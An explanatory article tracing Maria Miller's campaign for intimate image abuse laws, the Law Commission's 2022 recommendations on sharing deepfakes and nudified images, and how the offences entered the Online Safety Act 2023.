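# Maria Miller and the Law Commission's 2022 recommendations on intimate image abuse

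## Why did Maria Miller want the law on intimate images changed?

Intimate image abuse means taking or sharing sexual, nude or similarly private images of a person without consent, or threatening to share them. Campaigners usually include making fake ones. In July 2022 the Law Commission, the independent statutory body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, proposed new offences to deal with it. The Commission cannot change the law itself, so it needed ministers to adopt its proposals. Maria Miller was one of the politicians who pressed them to do so.

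Miller, a former Culture Secretary, was the Conservative MP for Basingstoke until 2024 and the first chair of the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee. She took up the issue in 2014, after a constituent contacted her about what people then called revenge pornography, intimate pictures that a former partner posts online.

### The 2014 campaign

Miller opened a short Commons debate on revenge pornography on 19 June 2014. According to Hansard's *Revenge Pornography Debate* (2014), she told MPs that the UK Safer Internet Centre had identified between 20 and 30 websites showing such pictures to viewers in the UK. One site asked victims for $400 to take the material down. She complained that the available laws predated the internet. Harassment law required a series of events, but many postings were one-offs. Copyright law offered a civil claim that few victims could afford to bring.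 She wanted a new offence of distributing a sexual image without the subject's permission, and suggested adding it to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The justice minister Shailesh Vara replied that the government already had a strong framework of offences, but he agreed to look at the area again.

Miller (2014), in *We need new a new law on revenge pornography*, supported her case with police figures showing that 149 victims had gone to eight police forces for help and only six cautions or charges had followed. By mid-October the government had agreed to change the law. Bedat (2014), in *Government announces new “revenge porn” legislation*, linked the change to Miller's call for action. The offence came into force in April 2015 as section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act, and Miller later said she had been involved in drafting it.

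The offence Parliament created differed in two ways from the one Miller had asked for. Prosecutors had to prove an intention to cause distress, and Parliament did not class the offence as sexual. Much of her later campaign concerned these differences.

### The law before 2022

The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, Section 33* (2015) made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph or film of someone without that person's consent and with the intention of causing them distress. The prosecution could not prove that intention merely by showing that distress was a natural and probable consequence of the disclosure. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. From June 2021 the offence also covered threats to disclose, if made with the same intention.

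The section 33 offence did not cover most fakes. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, Section 35* (2015) provided that an altered or combined picture was not "private and sexual" if it was so only because of the alteration. This excluded nudification, the use of software to turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. It also excluded pictures in which the victim appeared in the sexual scene only because someone had combined two images, as in a typical sexual deepfake. The government's explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* (2015) give nearly the same example, a non-sexual photograph of one person merged with a sexual photograph of another. The notes add that the offence did not cover an image generated entirely by computer, because it contained no photographic element. The offence did cover a genuine intimate photograph that someone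 had merely enhanced. Miller's later statement that section 33 excluded altered images was therefore a little broad, but correct for the images that concerned her.

Two other offences dealt with taking pictures. Voyeurism, under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, covered some pictures taken without consent for sexual gratification. Upskirting, which Parliament made a specific offence in 2019, covered pictures taken under a person's clothing for sexual gratification or to humiliate, distress or alarm the victim.

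These offences were inconsistent. In their briefing *Intimate Image Abuse*, the law professors McGlynn and Rackley (2021) pointed out that the prosecution had to prove one motive for voyeurism and a different one for sharing. No offence covered people who took or shared pictures for a laugh, for money or to raise their standing among friends. Victims of voyeurism automatically received anonymity because voyeurism was a sexual offence, but victims of image sharing did not.

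The Law Commission found much the same problems. Its *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims* (2021) listed altered images among the significant gaps in the law, along with "downblousing", taking pictures down a woman's top. Many victims had told the Commission that their cases were not prosecuted because prosecutors had to prove a specific motive.

### How the review arose

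Miller had already argued in 2018, over the bill that created the upskirting offence, that motive should not matter. The bill reached report stage, when the whole House of Commons debates amendments after a committee has examined a bill, on 5 September. Miller's amendments would have made all non-consensual upskirting a crime, whatever the purpose, and outlawed distributing the pictures. Durham University's *Criminalising rape pornography and image-based sexual abuse*, a submission on the impact of its own research, credits Clare McGlynn with helping Miller draft the amendments.

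In Hansard's *Voyeurism (Offences) (No. 2) Bill Debate* (2018), Miller argued that the issue should be lack of consent, since the police may never learn why someone took a picture or whether that person knew the victim. The government had modelled its bill on a Scottish law that, she said, had produced about three cases a year. She also distrusted official forecasts of low numbers. She told the House that the Crown Prosecution Service had once estimated fewer than ten revenge pornography cases a year, but the 2015 offence was now producing more than 500 convictions annually.

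The justice minister Lucy Frazer wanted to keep the motives in the law. She argued that somebody who took a picture for a laugh would probably be guilty anyway, because the joke depended on humiliating the victim. Without motives, she said, the law might catch children just over ten, the age of criminal responsibility, who meant no harm. A dangerous offender might also escape the sex offenders' register if the prosecution never had to prove a sexual motive. Miller denied that her amendment would affect the register. The Law Commission's 2021 proposals later offered a solution: a base offence with no motive to prove, and a more serious offence for people who acted for sexual gratification, which would carry registration in sufficiently grave cases.

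Frazer rejected the amendments but promised that the Ministry of Justice would ask the Commission to review the law on taking and sharing intimate images. The request would come after the Commission had completed the first phase of its ongoing work on abusive online communications.

Miller's committee published its own report seven weeks later, on 23 October 2018. The House of Commons' *7 ways the Government must tackle sexual harassment of women and girls* (2018) summarises its recommendation for a new law criminalising all "non-consensual creation and distribution" of such images, under which guilt would depend on the victim's consent rather than the perpetrator's motive. Because it covered "creation", such a law could apply to a person who made a fake and never showed it to anyone.

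The government had two months to respond and took more than six. The publications list for the UK Parliament's *Sexual harassment of women and girls in public places inquiry* dates the response to 8 May 2019. Maria Miller welcomed parts of it but listed the law on image-based sexual abuse among the recommendations that ministers did not accept. HuffPost UK's *New Plans To Tackle Sexual Harassment Against Women And Girls Unveiled* reported that ministers rejected the change because existing laws already captured the behaviour. They cited the Sexual Offences Act and, for repeated conduct, the Protection from Harassment Act. Miller said the government was "making the right noises" without doing anything "with teeth".

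Seven weeks after that refusal, on 26 June 2019, ministers announced the Law Commission review. In a written statement to Parliament, the justice minister Maynard (2019) said that the review honoured Frazer's commitment. She had given that commitment before the committee reported, so the review does not show that the committee changed ministers' minds. The government's announcement, *Law around non-consensual taking, making and sharing of sexual images* (2019), described the existing law as robust, named deepfake pornography among the review's subjects, and asked the Commission to consider automatic anonymity for victims of revenge pornography.

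Miller said victims would welcome the review. In HuffPost UK's *Cyber Flashing And Revenge Porn Victims Could Get Better Protection*, she still called for a specific law on image-based sexual abuse to replace the "fragmented approach". Others were angrier. Rachel Krys, co-director of the End Violence Against Women Coalition, called a two-year review "completely unacceptable" given how quickly online abuse was changing (EVAW, 2019). McGlynn said the urgency was clear without further consultation.

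They had reason to complain about the delay. Ministers had promised that the report would come out in summer 2021. In March 2021 the Law Commission's *Intimate image abuse consultation* (2021) gave the end of that year as the target, and in December a minister told MPs to expect the report by spring 2022. The Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent* was published on 7 July 2022, about a year late.

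### The debate of 2 December 2021

Maria Miller pressed for changes to the law before the Law Commission published its report. Shortly before the Commission opened its consultation in February 2021, she held a briefing in Parliament where she called the law "a patchwork of offences" and asked for a clear right to anonymity. On 2 December 2021 she secured a debate on deepfakes and nudification. It was an adjournment debate, a short debate in which a backbencher raises a subject and a minister answers.

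According to Hansard (2021), Miller defined deepfakes as pornographic images that merge existing pornography with the image of a person, usually a woman, who has not agreed to it. Her definition is narrower than the general one, which covers any image or video that software has made or altered so that it appears to show a real person. She explained that nudification software uses a large database of pornographic images to turn an everyday photograph into a new picture in which the subject seems to be naked.

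Miller's figures showed who was targeted and how easy the tools had become to use. The research firm Sensity had found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic, and that every pornographic deepfake it detected targeted women. Miller credited the 96% figure to Deeptrace, Sensity's former name, in a press release that also gave a count of deepfake videos from 2018 and 2019. The finding was therefore about two years old, and it was better evidence of the pattern of abuse than of how many people in Britain had suffered it.

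She also told MPs that one nudifying app had received 38 million hits in the first seven months of 2021. It rewarded users who shared links to their images by letting them process more pictures faster. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) gives the same total for the first eight months and describes the service as a website. The total counts visits, and one person may have made many of them, but it is still good evidence that the service was not obscure.

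Miller was less careful when she said that reports of intimate image abuse had risen by almost 90% in the past 12 months. According to her own press release, cases at the Revenge Porn Helpline rose by 87% in 2020 and by a further 24% in 2021.

Victims also described the harm they had suffered. A woman from Sheffield, whom the press release calls Helen, discovered in 2019 that someone had taken photographs from her social media, including some from her pregnancy, and put them on a pornographic website where users were invited to merge her face with explicit and violent material. The pictures had circulated for years before an acquaintance told her. She had nightmares and became anxious about leaving the house, and when she went to the police, they told her they could take no action. Miller also quoted "Alana", a victim whose account came from *Shattering Lives and Myths*, a report McGlynn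 had worked on. Alana said she felt violated twice, by the perpetrator and "because society doesn't recognise your harm".

Miller therefore argued that the new crimes should be sex offences. Offline, the criminal law treats a sexual act without consent as assault, abuse or rape. In her view, making a nude image of a woman who has not agreed to it was also a sexual act without consent, and using software to make it was no excuse. Classing the crimes as sex offences would also give victims automatic anonymity.

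She then asked for a comprehensive law against "the making, taking and sharing of intimate sexual images without consent" that explicitly covered deepfakes and nudification. She preferred to put it in the Online Safety Bill, the government's planned law on internet platforms, but suggested that ministers might introduce several linked bills instead of overloading one. She urged them to fast-track what she called the Law Commission's recommendations.

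James Cartlidge, the justice minister, agreed that the practice was grotesque but made no new commitments. In *2021 Speech on Digital Image Abuse*, Cartlidge (2021) said that the law was fully equipped to deal with fake indecent images of children, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 covered making them as well as sharing them. He was more guarded about adults, saying that a person who shared a deepfake "may" already be committing an offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, harassment, or sending a grossly offensive or false message. He mentioned one harassment conviction, of a person who had uploaded clothed pictures of a colleague beside pornographic pictures of women of similar build. He also noted that Pornhub, Twitter and Reddit had banned deepfakes, and concluded that the law could deal with the behaviour "in most scenarios".

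Cartlidge's answer was more confident than the Commission had been nine months earlier. None of the offences he listed for adults covered merely making an image. Miller called his answer a "shopping list" full of gaps and asked for something broad enough that Parliament would not have to play "whack-a-mole". Cartlidge accepted that ministers should consider the broader picture, but said that specific offences often grow out of individual campaigns.

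Their exchange ended in a misunderstanding about timing. Miller said that the Commission had already finished its deliberations, so ministers could act at once. Cartlidge replied that she was thinking of a separate review, of communications offences, and that the one on intimate images was still under way. He was right that the intimate images review was unfinished. The proposals Miller wanted to fast-track were provisional, from the February consultation, and would not have met her demand in full, because the Commission had proposed making it an offence to share altered images or threaten to share them, but not to make them.

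## What did the Law Commission recommend for altered and deepfake images?

In its final report of 7 July 2022, the Law Commission recommended that sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, should be a crime even if the image is fake, but that making a fake image should not be. It had taken the same position in its consultation.

The Commission had received 354 written responses from lawyers, judges, police, doctors, academics, victim support groups and members of the public. Its report contains 54 recommendations, which the blog barnoldlaw reprinted in *Sexting* (2022). The central ones would repeal the existing intimate image offences, including section 33, and replace them with five new ones.

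### The five offences

| Offence | What the prosecution would have to prove | Court and maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Base offence | The defendant intentionally took or shared an intimate image, the victim did not consent, and the defendant did not reasonably believe that she did | Magistrates' court only; six months |
| Humiliation, alarm or distress | The defendant intentionally took or shared the image without consent, either to cause the victim humiliation, alarm or distress or so that someone would look at it for that purpose | Either court; two or three years in the Crown Court |
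| Sexual gratification | The elements of the base offence, plus an intention that the defendant or someone else would look at the image for sexual gratification | Either court; two or three years in the Crown Court |
| Threat | The defendant threatened to share an intimate image and either intended the victim to fear that he would do it or was reckless about that | Either court; two or three years in the Crown Court |
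| Installing | The defendant installed equipment so that he or someone else could take an intimate image without consent | Magistrates' court if the plan was a base offence; either court if it was a more serious one |

The base offence was the biggest change, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove a motive. The Law Commission noted that a case could fail on that point even when the perpetrator admitted what he had done. Over 300 consultees supported the new offence. The Commission's impact assessment cited figures from 34 police forces, which recorded at least 28,201 reports of the section 33 offence between April 2015 and December 2021. Only 6.2% led to a charge or summons, although the figures do not show how many of the others failed over motive. The Commission estimated that its full package would cost about £26 million over ten years, mostly because of the base offence.

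Because the offence was so wide, the Commission proposed a defence of "reasonable excuse" for taking or sharing an image. The defence covered preventing or prosecuting crime, legal proceedings, the administration of justice, genuine medical, scientific or educational purposes, and the public interest. The defendant would have to prove the excuse on the balance of probabilities. The Commission expected public interest cases to be rare, and gave the example of a sexual image that was the only way to prove a news story of substantial national interest. It also excluded from the offence ordinary family pictures of young children, and pictures connected with a child's medical care if a parent had consented.

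The two offences with a specific intent carried longer sentences because the Commission considered the perpetrator more culpable, though it did not claim that their victims suffer more. If the prosecution could not prove the intent, the court could still convict of the base offence. An adult convicted of the sexual gratification offence would go on the sex offenders' register if the victim was under 18, or if the court imposed prison, detention in hospital or a community sentence of at least 12 months.

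The threat offence would cover implied and conditional threats, threats made to a third party, and threats to share an image that does not exist. The prosecution would not have to prove that the perpetrator wanted to cause distress. The installing offence was aimed at hidden cameras in places such as holiday lets and toilets, where it may be impossible to tell whether the camera ever recorded anyone.

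All complainants would automatically receive lifetime anonymity. They would also qualify for special measures at trial, such as giving evidence from behind a screen or by video link, and the defendant could not personally cross-examine them.

Some consultees worried about criminalising children, as Lucy Frazer had in 2018, but the Commission decided that the offences should apply to perpetrators of all ages. It had heard that pupils were creating sexualised deepfakes of teachers and passing them around their classes. It relied on guidance to prosecutors to prevent prosecutions that would not be in the public interest.

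### How altered images fit

The Commission defined an image as a photograph or video. An image was intimate if it was sexual, nude or partially nude, or showed someone using the toilet. "Sexual" meant anything a reasonable person would consider sexual. "Nude or partially nude" covered genitals, buttocks and breasts, whether bare or in underwear, and any picture in which the victim was at least as exposed as in underwear. The definition excluded things people ordinarily see on a public street, such as a kiss or a man's bare chest, but it included intimate images of breastfeeding.

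The Law Commission recommended judging an image by what it showed, not by what the victim was wearing or doing when it was taken. This made it easy to include the fakes that section 33 had left out. Anyone who shared a nudified photograph of a woman without her consent would be as guilty as someone who shared a genuine nude, as long as it appeared to be an intimate image of her. The rule would apply however the image was made, including by deepfake video, nudifying apps, Photoshop, or physical cutting and pasting.

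The Commission also defined sharing broadly, to include showing someone a picture, sending an encrypted file, and sending a link to a file the sender had stored. The definition did not cover telling someone where to find a picture that a third person had already posted. A member of a deepfake forum who sent friends a link to another member's fake would therefore commit no offence, although the member who posted it would.

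Another exclusion would protect people who shared images that were already public with the victim's consent. It would seldom help someone who reposted a deepfake, because the victim would not normally have consented to the first posting. In that case, the person reposting it would be protected only if he reasonably believed that she had consented.

### A worked example

The Commission recommended against criminalising the making or possession of altered intimate images. Under its scheme, a man who uses an app to make a fully dressed colleague look naked in her holiday photograph, and keeps the result on his phone, commits no offence. Section 33 does not apply either, because he has not disclosed anything.

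For example, a man alters a picture of a colleague to make it intimate, then shows it to a friend as a joke. Section 33 does not cover this, both because the picture is intimate only as a result of his alteration and because he did not intend to distress her. Under the Commission's scheme, he commits the base offence and could go to prison for up to six months. If the prosecution could prove that he meant to humiliate her, he would face the more serious charge.

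Next he sends the picture to the colleague to distress her. He now has the motive that section 33 required, but the picture is still altered, and section 33 did not cover sending an image to the person it depicts. Prosecutors would have to use harassment or communications offences. The Commission's definition of sharing expressly included sending an image to the victim, so he would be committing the humiliation, alarm or distress offence, which would carry a maximum sentence of two or three years.

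Finally, he threatens to post the picture online. Section 33 had covered threats since 2021, but the Law Commission said the existing offences did not cover threats to share altered images. Under its recommendations, he would commit the threat offence if he intended her to fear that he would post the picture, or was reckless about whether she would fear it. He would be guilty even if he had already deleted the picture.

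### Why the Commission rejected an offence of making

Consultees told the Law Commission that making fake intimate images may be common and can cause similar harms to other intimate image abuse. The Commission nevertheless concluded that "most of the harm arises" when someone shares the image or threatens to do so, and the offences it proposed would cover both.

Colette Allen, writing on the media law blog Inforrm, set out and criticised the Commission's fuller reasoning in chapter 4 of the report. The Commission accepted that making a sexual deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy, but thought a woman who does not know about the image suffers little or no harm. It weighed this against the maker's right to freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which its terms of reference required it to consider. It decided that criminalising the making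 of sexual deepfakes would interfere disproportionately with that right.

A woman may not know about a secret photograph either, yet the Commission wanted taking one to remain a crime. It argued that taking a photograph violates privacy more tangibly, and violates sexual autonomy whether or not the victim finds out. This distinction makes some sense, because a hidden camera records a woman's real body at a moment she meant to keep private, while a nudifying app only estimates what she looks like.

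Allen found the Commission's position inconsistent with its recommendation that prosecutors should not have to prove harm. In her view, that recommendation implied that the act itself was wrong, whatever its consequences. If so, the Commission could not excuse making such images on the ground that it did little harm.

This objection does not quite work, because harm can be a good reason to make an act a crime even if prosecutors don't have to prove it in each case. Drink-driving is illegal because it is dangerous, but the prosecutor does not have to show that the driver hit anyone. The Commission did not require proof of harm because victims react in different ways, and because having to prove it would be hard on them and would cause prosecutions to fail. McGlynn and Rackley (2021) had supported this approach in *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse*.

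Allen's point about autonomy is stronger. The Commission wanted to criminalise secret photography partly because it violates the victim's autonomy even if she never finds out, and it accepted that making a deepfake violates her autonomy too, so the two acts differ in degree. McGlynn and Toparlak, in *The ‘new voyeurism’*, argue that the law should treat them alike. In a separate briefing, *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024), they add that these images feel real to victims, and quote one who said that looking at the original, once treasured photographs "feels like the picture of an assault". But that victim knew about the fakes, so the quotation does not show what harm a woman suffers if she never learns of them.

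The installing offence is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's reasoning. A man who hid a camera in a toilet would be guilty even if it never recorded anything, because the Commission regarded the installation itself as a violation. He does intend a further crime, which a man who makes a deepfake for himself may not. But the same logic would support an offence of making a fake with intent to share it, and McGlynn and Toparlak list such an offence among the narrower options for reform.

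The Commission also had little evidence about fakes that stay private. In its impact assessment, it cited a report of thousands of victims of a single nudifying tool, but said it did not know how many of the images were later shared. The government's policy paper *Criminal Justice Bill* (2024) said the Commission had found "insufficient evidence of harm" to criminalise making an image without sharing it. That finding is more modest than some critics suggest. Ward (2025), in *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, says the Commission held that harm arises only from sharing or threats, but the Commission had said that most of the harm does.

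Allen, like McGlynn and Toparlak, points out that a file can leak, for example through hacking, and Allen holds the maker responsible for creating that risk. The same risk exists when someone keeps a former partner's genuine nude pictures, which the Commission also declined to criminalise. The Commission feared that a possession offence would catch people who had forgotten where they had stored a file, and that the police could not act on every report. The first concern does not apply to making an image, which is deliberate.

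The free expression argument depends on the finding that making a deepfake does little harm. The Commission was willing to restrict the sharing of deepfakes, so it did not treat the maker's right as absolute. Some opponents of a making offence compare a private deepfake to a sexual fantasy, but McGlynn and Toparlak reply that a fantasy does not produce a file that someone can share. Allen also thought that the Commission had neglected women's freedom of expression, since women may stop posting ordinary photographs if anyone can turn them into pornography. She cited Jonathon Penney's finding that online abuse silences women more than men. However, her examples from his research concern abuse that women know about, so they support her case less directly than she suggests.

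Another objection is practical, that the police would rarely discover a fake its maker kept to himself. McGlynn and Toparlak accept this, but argue that an offence would still influence how people and companies behave. They note that the largest deepfake pornography site and a nudifying app blocked access from the UK after ministers proposed a creation offence in 2024.

The Commission had good reason to treat sharing altered images as more serious than making them. Its case for leaving all making lawful was weaker, given what it had accepted about autonomy and how little it knew about images that people made but did not share.

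### How campaigners responded

Women's groups got much of what they had asked for. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Law Commission reforms would strengthen protections for women and girls online* (2022) welcomed the report on the day it came out and restated the campaigners' view that the law should depend on consent, not motive, as the recommended base offence did. The EVAW and Faith and VAWG Coalition's *Intimate Image Abuse Consultation response* (2021) had also asked for the law to include altered and deepfake images, and the recommended sharing and threat offences covered them.

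They also asked for a "straightforward single offence", but the Commission chose a tiered scheme. Another request was to include pictures that are intimate by a woman's religious or cultural standards, such as one of a woman without the clothing she wears in public for modesty. The Commission agreed that sharing such pictures can cause serious harm, but left them out because including them would make the boundaries of the offence uncertain and because it would be hard to prove that the perpetrator knew the picture was intimate to her.

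The Revenge Porn Helpline contributed through the organisation that runs it, South West Grid for Learning, which the Law Commission's *Appendix 1* lists as a consultee. The Commission also used the Helpline's figures, which showed that reports of intimate image abuse rose by 300% between 2018 and 2021.

According to JURIST's *UK Law Commission recommends criminal reforms surrounding non-consensual sexual images* (2022), the victims' advocate Emily Hunt called the anonymity proposals "a vital step" that would encourage more people to report offences. Others, including Vanessa Morse, chief executive of the campaign group CEASE, thought the reforms did not go far enough.

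## How did Miller press the government, and what did it promise?

Before the Law Commission reported, Miller had already begun pressing ministers to legislate. She introduced her own bill in the 2021–22 session. UK Parliament's *Intimate Images (Offences) Bill* (2022) gives its purpose as creating offences of "taking, making and sharing" intimate images without consent. It was a presentation bill, which any backbencher can introduce but which seldom becomes law. The Online Safety Bill was more likely to become law because the government wanted to pass it.

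On 22 March 2022, Miller asked the minister Victoria Atkins whether the government would add the Commission's recommendations to that bill before it reached the House of Lords, or "look for others to do that on her behalf". According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2022), a copy of the Hansard record, Atkins said that this was a very complicated area of law and that ministers would look carefully at "implementing or acknowledging" whatever the Commission advised, which committed them to very little.

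Miller returned to the subject on 19 April, when MPs held their first full debate on the bill. In Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022), she argues that a law based on consent would not go out of date as technology and perpetrators' motives change, because the victim's lack of consent stays the same. She gave the example of deepfake pornography, which she called "currently totally lawful". She was right that making it of an adult was lawful, but she overstated the case on sharing it, which other offences might cover, as James Cartlidge had told her in December.

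### The bill committee

Miller then sat on the committee of MPs that examined the bill line by line. On 14 June the digital minister, Chris Philp, told her that the bill already partly met her concern because it contained a new offence of sending harmful communications. He said the prosecution would have to prove a real and substantial risk of serious distress to the likely audience, and an intention to cause harm. He added that he could think of few reasons to send someone's naked picture without consent except to cause distress (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

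This was a poor fit for intimate images, because some people share them for a laugh or for money. The reference to the "likely audience" was also a problem, because if a man posts a deepfake of a colleague on a forum for people who enjoy deepfakes, the audience is unlikely to be distressed and the colleague may never see it.

Philp acknowledged that Miller wanted a test based only on consent, and said Parliament could legislate once the Commission had reported. She asked him to confirm that the Online Safety Bill was a suitable place for this legislation. She said that nudification and deepfakes were advancing and that the police found the existing law hard to apply. She argued that a straightforward offence of publishing such images would help the police and make perpetrators understand that they were committing a crime.

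A week later, Philp explained his worry about consent tests when the committee discussed cyberflashing, the sending of unsolicited pictures of genitals. Some members wanted to make lack of consent enough for a conviction. Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Debates between Maria Miller and Chris Philp* records him saying that someone who misjudged a situation might then commit a crime almost by accident, and asking whether a couple exchanging pictures would have to agree to each one. Miller replied that the criminal law already punishes people who act recklessly. The Commission's base offence for intimate images dealt with most of Philp's worry, because a person who reasonably believed that the subject consented would not be guilty.

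On 28 June Miller told Philp that the Commission would publish its report on 7 July, a week after the committee was due to finish. She called the timing unfortunate and hoped it would not stop him dealing with the report in the bill. Philp said the new offence was extremely important but was the Ministry of Justice's responsibility, and he was sure she would press his colleagues there.

The bill returned to the Commons on 12 July, five days after the report came out. In her interventions that day, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *26 Maria Miller debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture, Media*, Miller spoke about women driven offline by abuse and about whether Ofcom, the communications regulator, would issue a code of practice on violence against women and girls. She did not raise the Commission's report in them.

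Miller questioned the Ministry of Justice on 18 October 2022. She quoted the Commission's finding that gaps in the law left victims "without effective recourse", and asked ministers to act "rather than just talking about it". She suggested using the Online Safety Bill or introducing a separate bill, as they had for upskirting. The minister, Rachel Maclean, praised her record as a campaigner but said it was right to take time over the recommendations. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2022) shows that Maclean offered her a meeting but gave no date for legislation.

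### Why the criminal law mattered to platforms

Miller would have accepted a separate bill, but she thought intimate image abuse belonged in the Online Safety Bill because that bill dealt with platforms. The bill's strongest duties, which Ofcom would enforce, covered only illegal content, so they would not apply to kinds of picture that were legal to share. Miller told the Commons in December that Ofcom would regulate platforms partly by "their adherence to the criminal law", so the criminal law had to recognise the harm.

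Philp had explained in June that any new offence with an individual victim would automatically count as illegal content under the bill, whichever Act created it. Ministers could then ask Parliament to approve an order adding it to a list of priority offences. The listing mattered because companies had to act to prevent priority offences, not just respond to them afterwards.

A man who posts a nudified picture of a colleague as a joke has not committed the section 33 offence, so the platform could not treat the post as illegal on that ground. It could do so if lack of consent were enough for the offence.

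A consent test would also be easier for a platform to apply. Ofcom's Kevin Bakhurst had told the committee that intent "might be quite tricky for the platforms to pick up on". A moderator can seldom tell from a picture why someone posted it, but the woman in it can say she did not consent.

### New clauses 45 to 50

By the time ministers announced their plans in November 2022, Miller had tabled six new clauses on intimate images, with support from MPs in other parties. The clauses turned the Commission's recommendations into draft law, as far as the bill's scope allowed. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill, As Amended* (2022) contains their full text.

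Clause 45 was the Commission's base offence but covered only sharing. It had the same elements and maximum sentence of six months, and its definition of "intimate" and its exclusions closely followed the Commission's.

The next three clauses created the more serious offences, each carrying up to three years in prison in the Crown Court. Clause 46 covered sharing intimate images to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, clause 47 sharing them for sexual gratification, and clause 48 threatening to share them. Clauses 49 and 50 amended existing Acts to give complainants the special measures and anonymity that the Commission had recommended.

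Clause 45 covered deepfakes through its definition of a photograph or film. Subsection (10) included any image that appeared to be a photograph or film, even one made entirely with computer graphics, which section 33 had left out. It also included images altered by computer, such as a nudified photograph or a pornographic video with the victim's face added. The other three offences used the same definition. Miller described the coverage of deepfakes as crucial when she explained the clauses to her constituents.

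The drafting had two weaknesses. The offence applied to an intimate image "of another person", and a defendant might have argued that a film of one woman's body with another woman's face was not an intimate film of the second woman. Subsection (10) would have provided a strong argument against this, but the wording could have been clearer. Clause 45 also listed five defences, including the prevention of crime and the public interest, and joined the last two with "and". Under a literal reading, a journalist would have had to prove all five. Miller can hardly have meant that, and government lawyers would have had to correct it.

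### The announcement of 25 November 2022

In a press release on 25 November, *New laws to better protect victims from abuse of intimate images* (2022), the government promised an amendment to the Online Safety Bill on sharing intimate images, which would specifically criminalise the sharing of deepfakes for the first time. A further package of laws would cover hidden cameras and downblousing, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already pledged to outlaw. The government set no deadline for this package, saying only that it would come "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

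Ministers plainly wanted Miller to share the credit, since the press release said that the announcement "builds on the campaign of Dame Maria Miller MP" before it mentioned the Law Commission's recommendations.

Dominic Raab, the justice secretary, was more cautious in a letter to the Law Commission on the same day. He said he aimed to bring "some of these measures" forward in the Online Safety Bill, through government amendments in the House of Lords. These would deal with the sending of images, including the perpetrator's intent and the types of image covered. The rest would take longer, because creating new offences meant repealing and replacing interconnected old ones. Raab called the letter an interim response and promised a full one "in due course".

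The government and the Law Commission described the commitment differently. The government's press release said that ministers would take forward "several" of the recommendations, while the Commission announced, without qualification, that the government had confirmed its intention to implement them. The difference was partly one of emphasis, because the government's list included the base offence, the two offences with a specific intent, the threat offence and the installing offence, which made up most of the scheme. But the Commission also said that the later package would give victims automatic anonymity, which the press release did not mention.

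Maria Miller very much welcomed the announcement, which she said had come after an eight-year campaign, but she kept her clauses tabled. She wanted to use them to find out "exactly when and how" ministers would amend the bill, and to make sure the changes fully reflected the Commission's recommendations, "including anonymity for victims". She also wanted a standing committee of Parliament to monitor how the Act worked in practice.

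Miller expected the new law to make platforms stop people posting such images, as well as take them down quickly. That was a little optimistic because, as Philp had explained, platforms would have a duty to prevent a new offence only if Parliament also added it to the priority list.

### The exchange of 5 December 2022

MPs debated Miller's clauses ten days later, at report stage. She said the debate was necessary because the government had still not tabled any amendments. Successive ministers had been very positive, she said, but "we still have not seen pen being put to paper". Parallel Parliament has her speech and the minister's reply.

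Miller spent much of her speech giving evidence that the problem was large and varied. More than 12,000 people had reported almost 200,000 pieces of content to the Revenge Porn Helpline in five years. Two in three victims said the perpetrator was a current or former partner. One in four calls to the Helpline concerned threats, and in 2020 almost 3,000 people, mostly men, had received demands for money related to sexual images. These figures especially supported a separate threat offence, because a blackmailer may never share anything. She cited two bodies in support of anonymity. The legal committee of the Council of His Majesty's District Judges favoured extending it automatically to these victims, and Women's Aid had warned that some black and minoritised women risked being disowned or even killed if their names came out.

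Miller offered to withdraw her clauses if the government met two conditions. It had to confirm that it would add the recommendations within the bill's scope before the bill reached the Lords, and say how it would deal quickly with taking and making intimate images, which fell outside that scope.

Paul Scully, now the digital minister, said the government shared Miller's concern about deepfakes and would bring forward amendments in the Lords. Miller asked whether he meant to implement the recommendations before the bill reached the Lords. He replied, "I cannot confirm today at what stage we will legislate," and added that ministers would give the recommendations due consideration. Miller objected that the Commons would have no other stage to discuss the matter in. She said, "Either it will be done or it will not." Scully answered, "We are ahead of the Lords on publication, so yes is the answer."

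It is unclear exactly what he had agreed to. Miller had asked about implementing the recommendations before the Lords stages, but Scully and Raab had both said that the amendments would come during those stages. His remark about "publication" may have meant only that the government would publish its amendments before the Lords debated them. He said nothing in that answer about anonymity or a date for the wider package. Still, Miller had got a minister to say yes on the record, after nine months in which his colleagues had told her they were considering it.

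### What Parliament passed

The government published its amendments on 27 June 2023, when the bill was already in the Lords. If Scully had promised to act before the bill arrived there, he broke that promise. The timing did match Raab's plan to amend the bill during its Lords stages.

According to *Government crackdown on image-based abuse* (2023), the base offence would carry up to six months in prison, and sharing an image to cause distress, alarm or humiliation, or for sexual gratification, up to two years. The announcement again credited Miller, along with Georgia Harrison, a campaigner whose former partner had abused her in this way. The wider reforms would still have to wait for parliamentary time.

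Maria Miller was delighted. She said that intimate image abuse would "become a sex crime", and that the amendments were closely based on the Commission's work and reflected those she had tabled. She hoped the prospect of the sex offenders' register would deter people who thought their actions had no consequences. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023) records that in September she told the Commons she had enjoyed working on the amendments with the justice minister Edward Argar.

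The bill became law on 26 October 2023, according to the government's *Online Safety Act new criminal offences circular*. Section 188 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* added the new offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66B. They apply to a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. This wording settles the doubt about Miller's draft, because a convincing deepfake appears to show the victim even if the body is someone else's. The College of Policing, which sets standards for the police, tells officers that the wording covers deepfakes and that the section came into force on 31 January 2024. The old section 33 offence now applies only to conduct before that date, according to Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media*.

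The Act matched Miller's clauses on the main points, and both followed the sharing half of the Commission's scheme.

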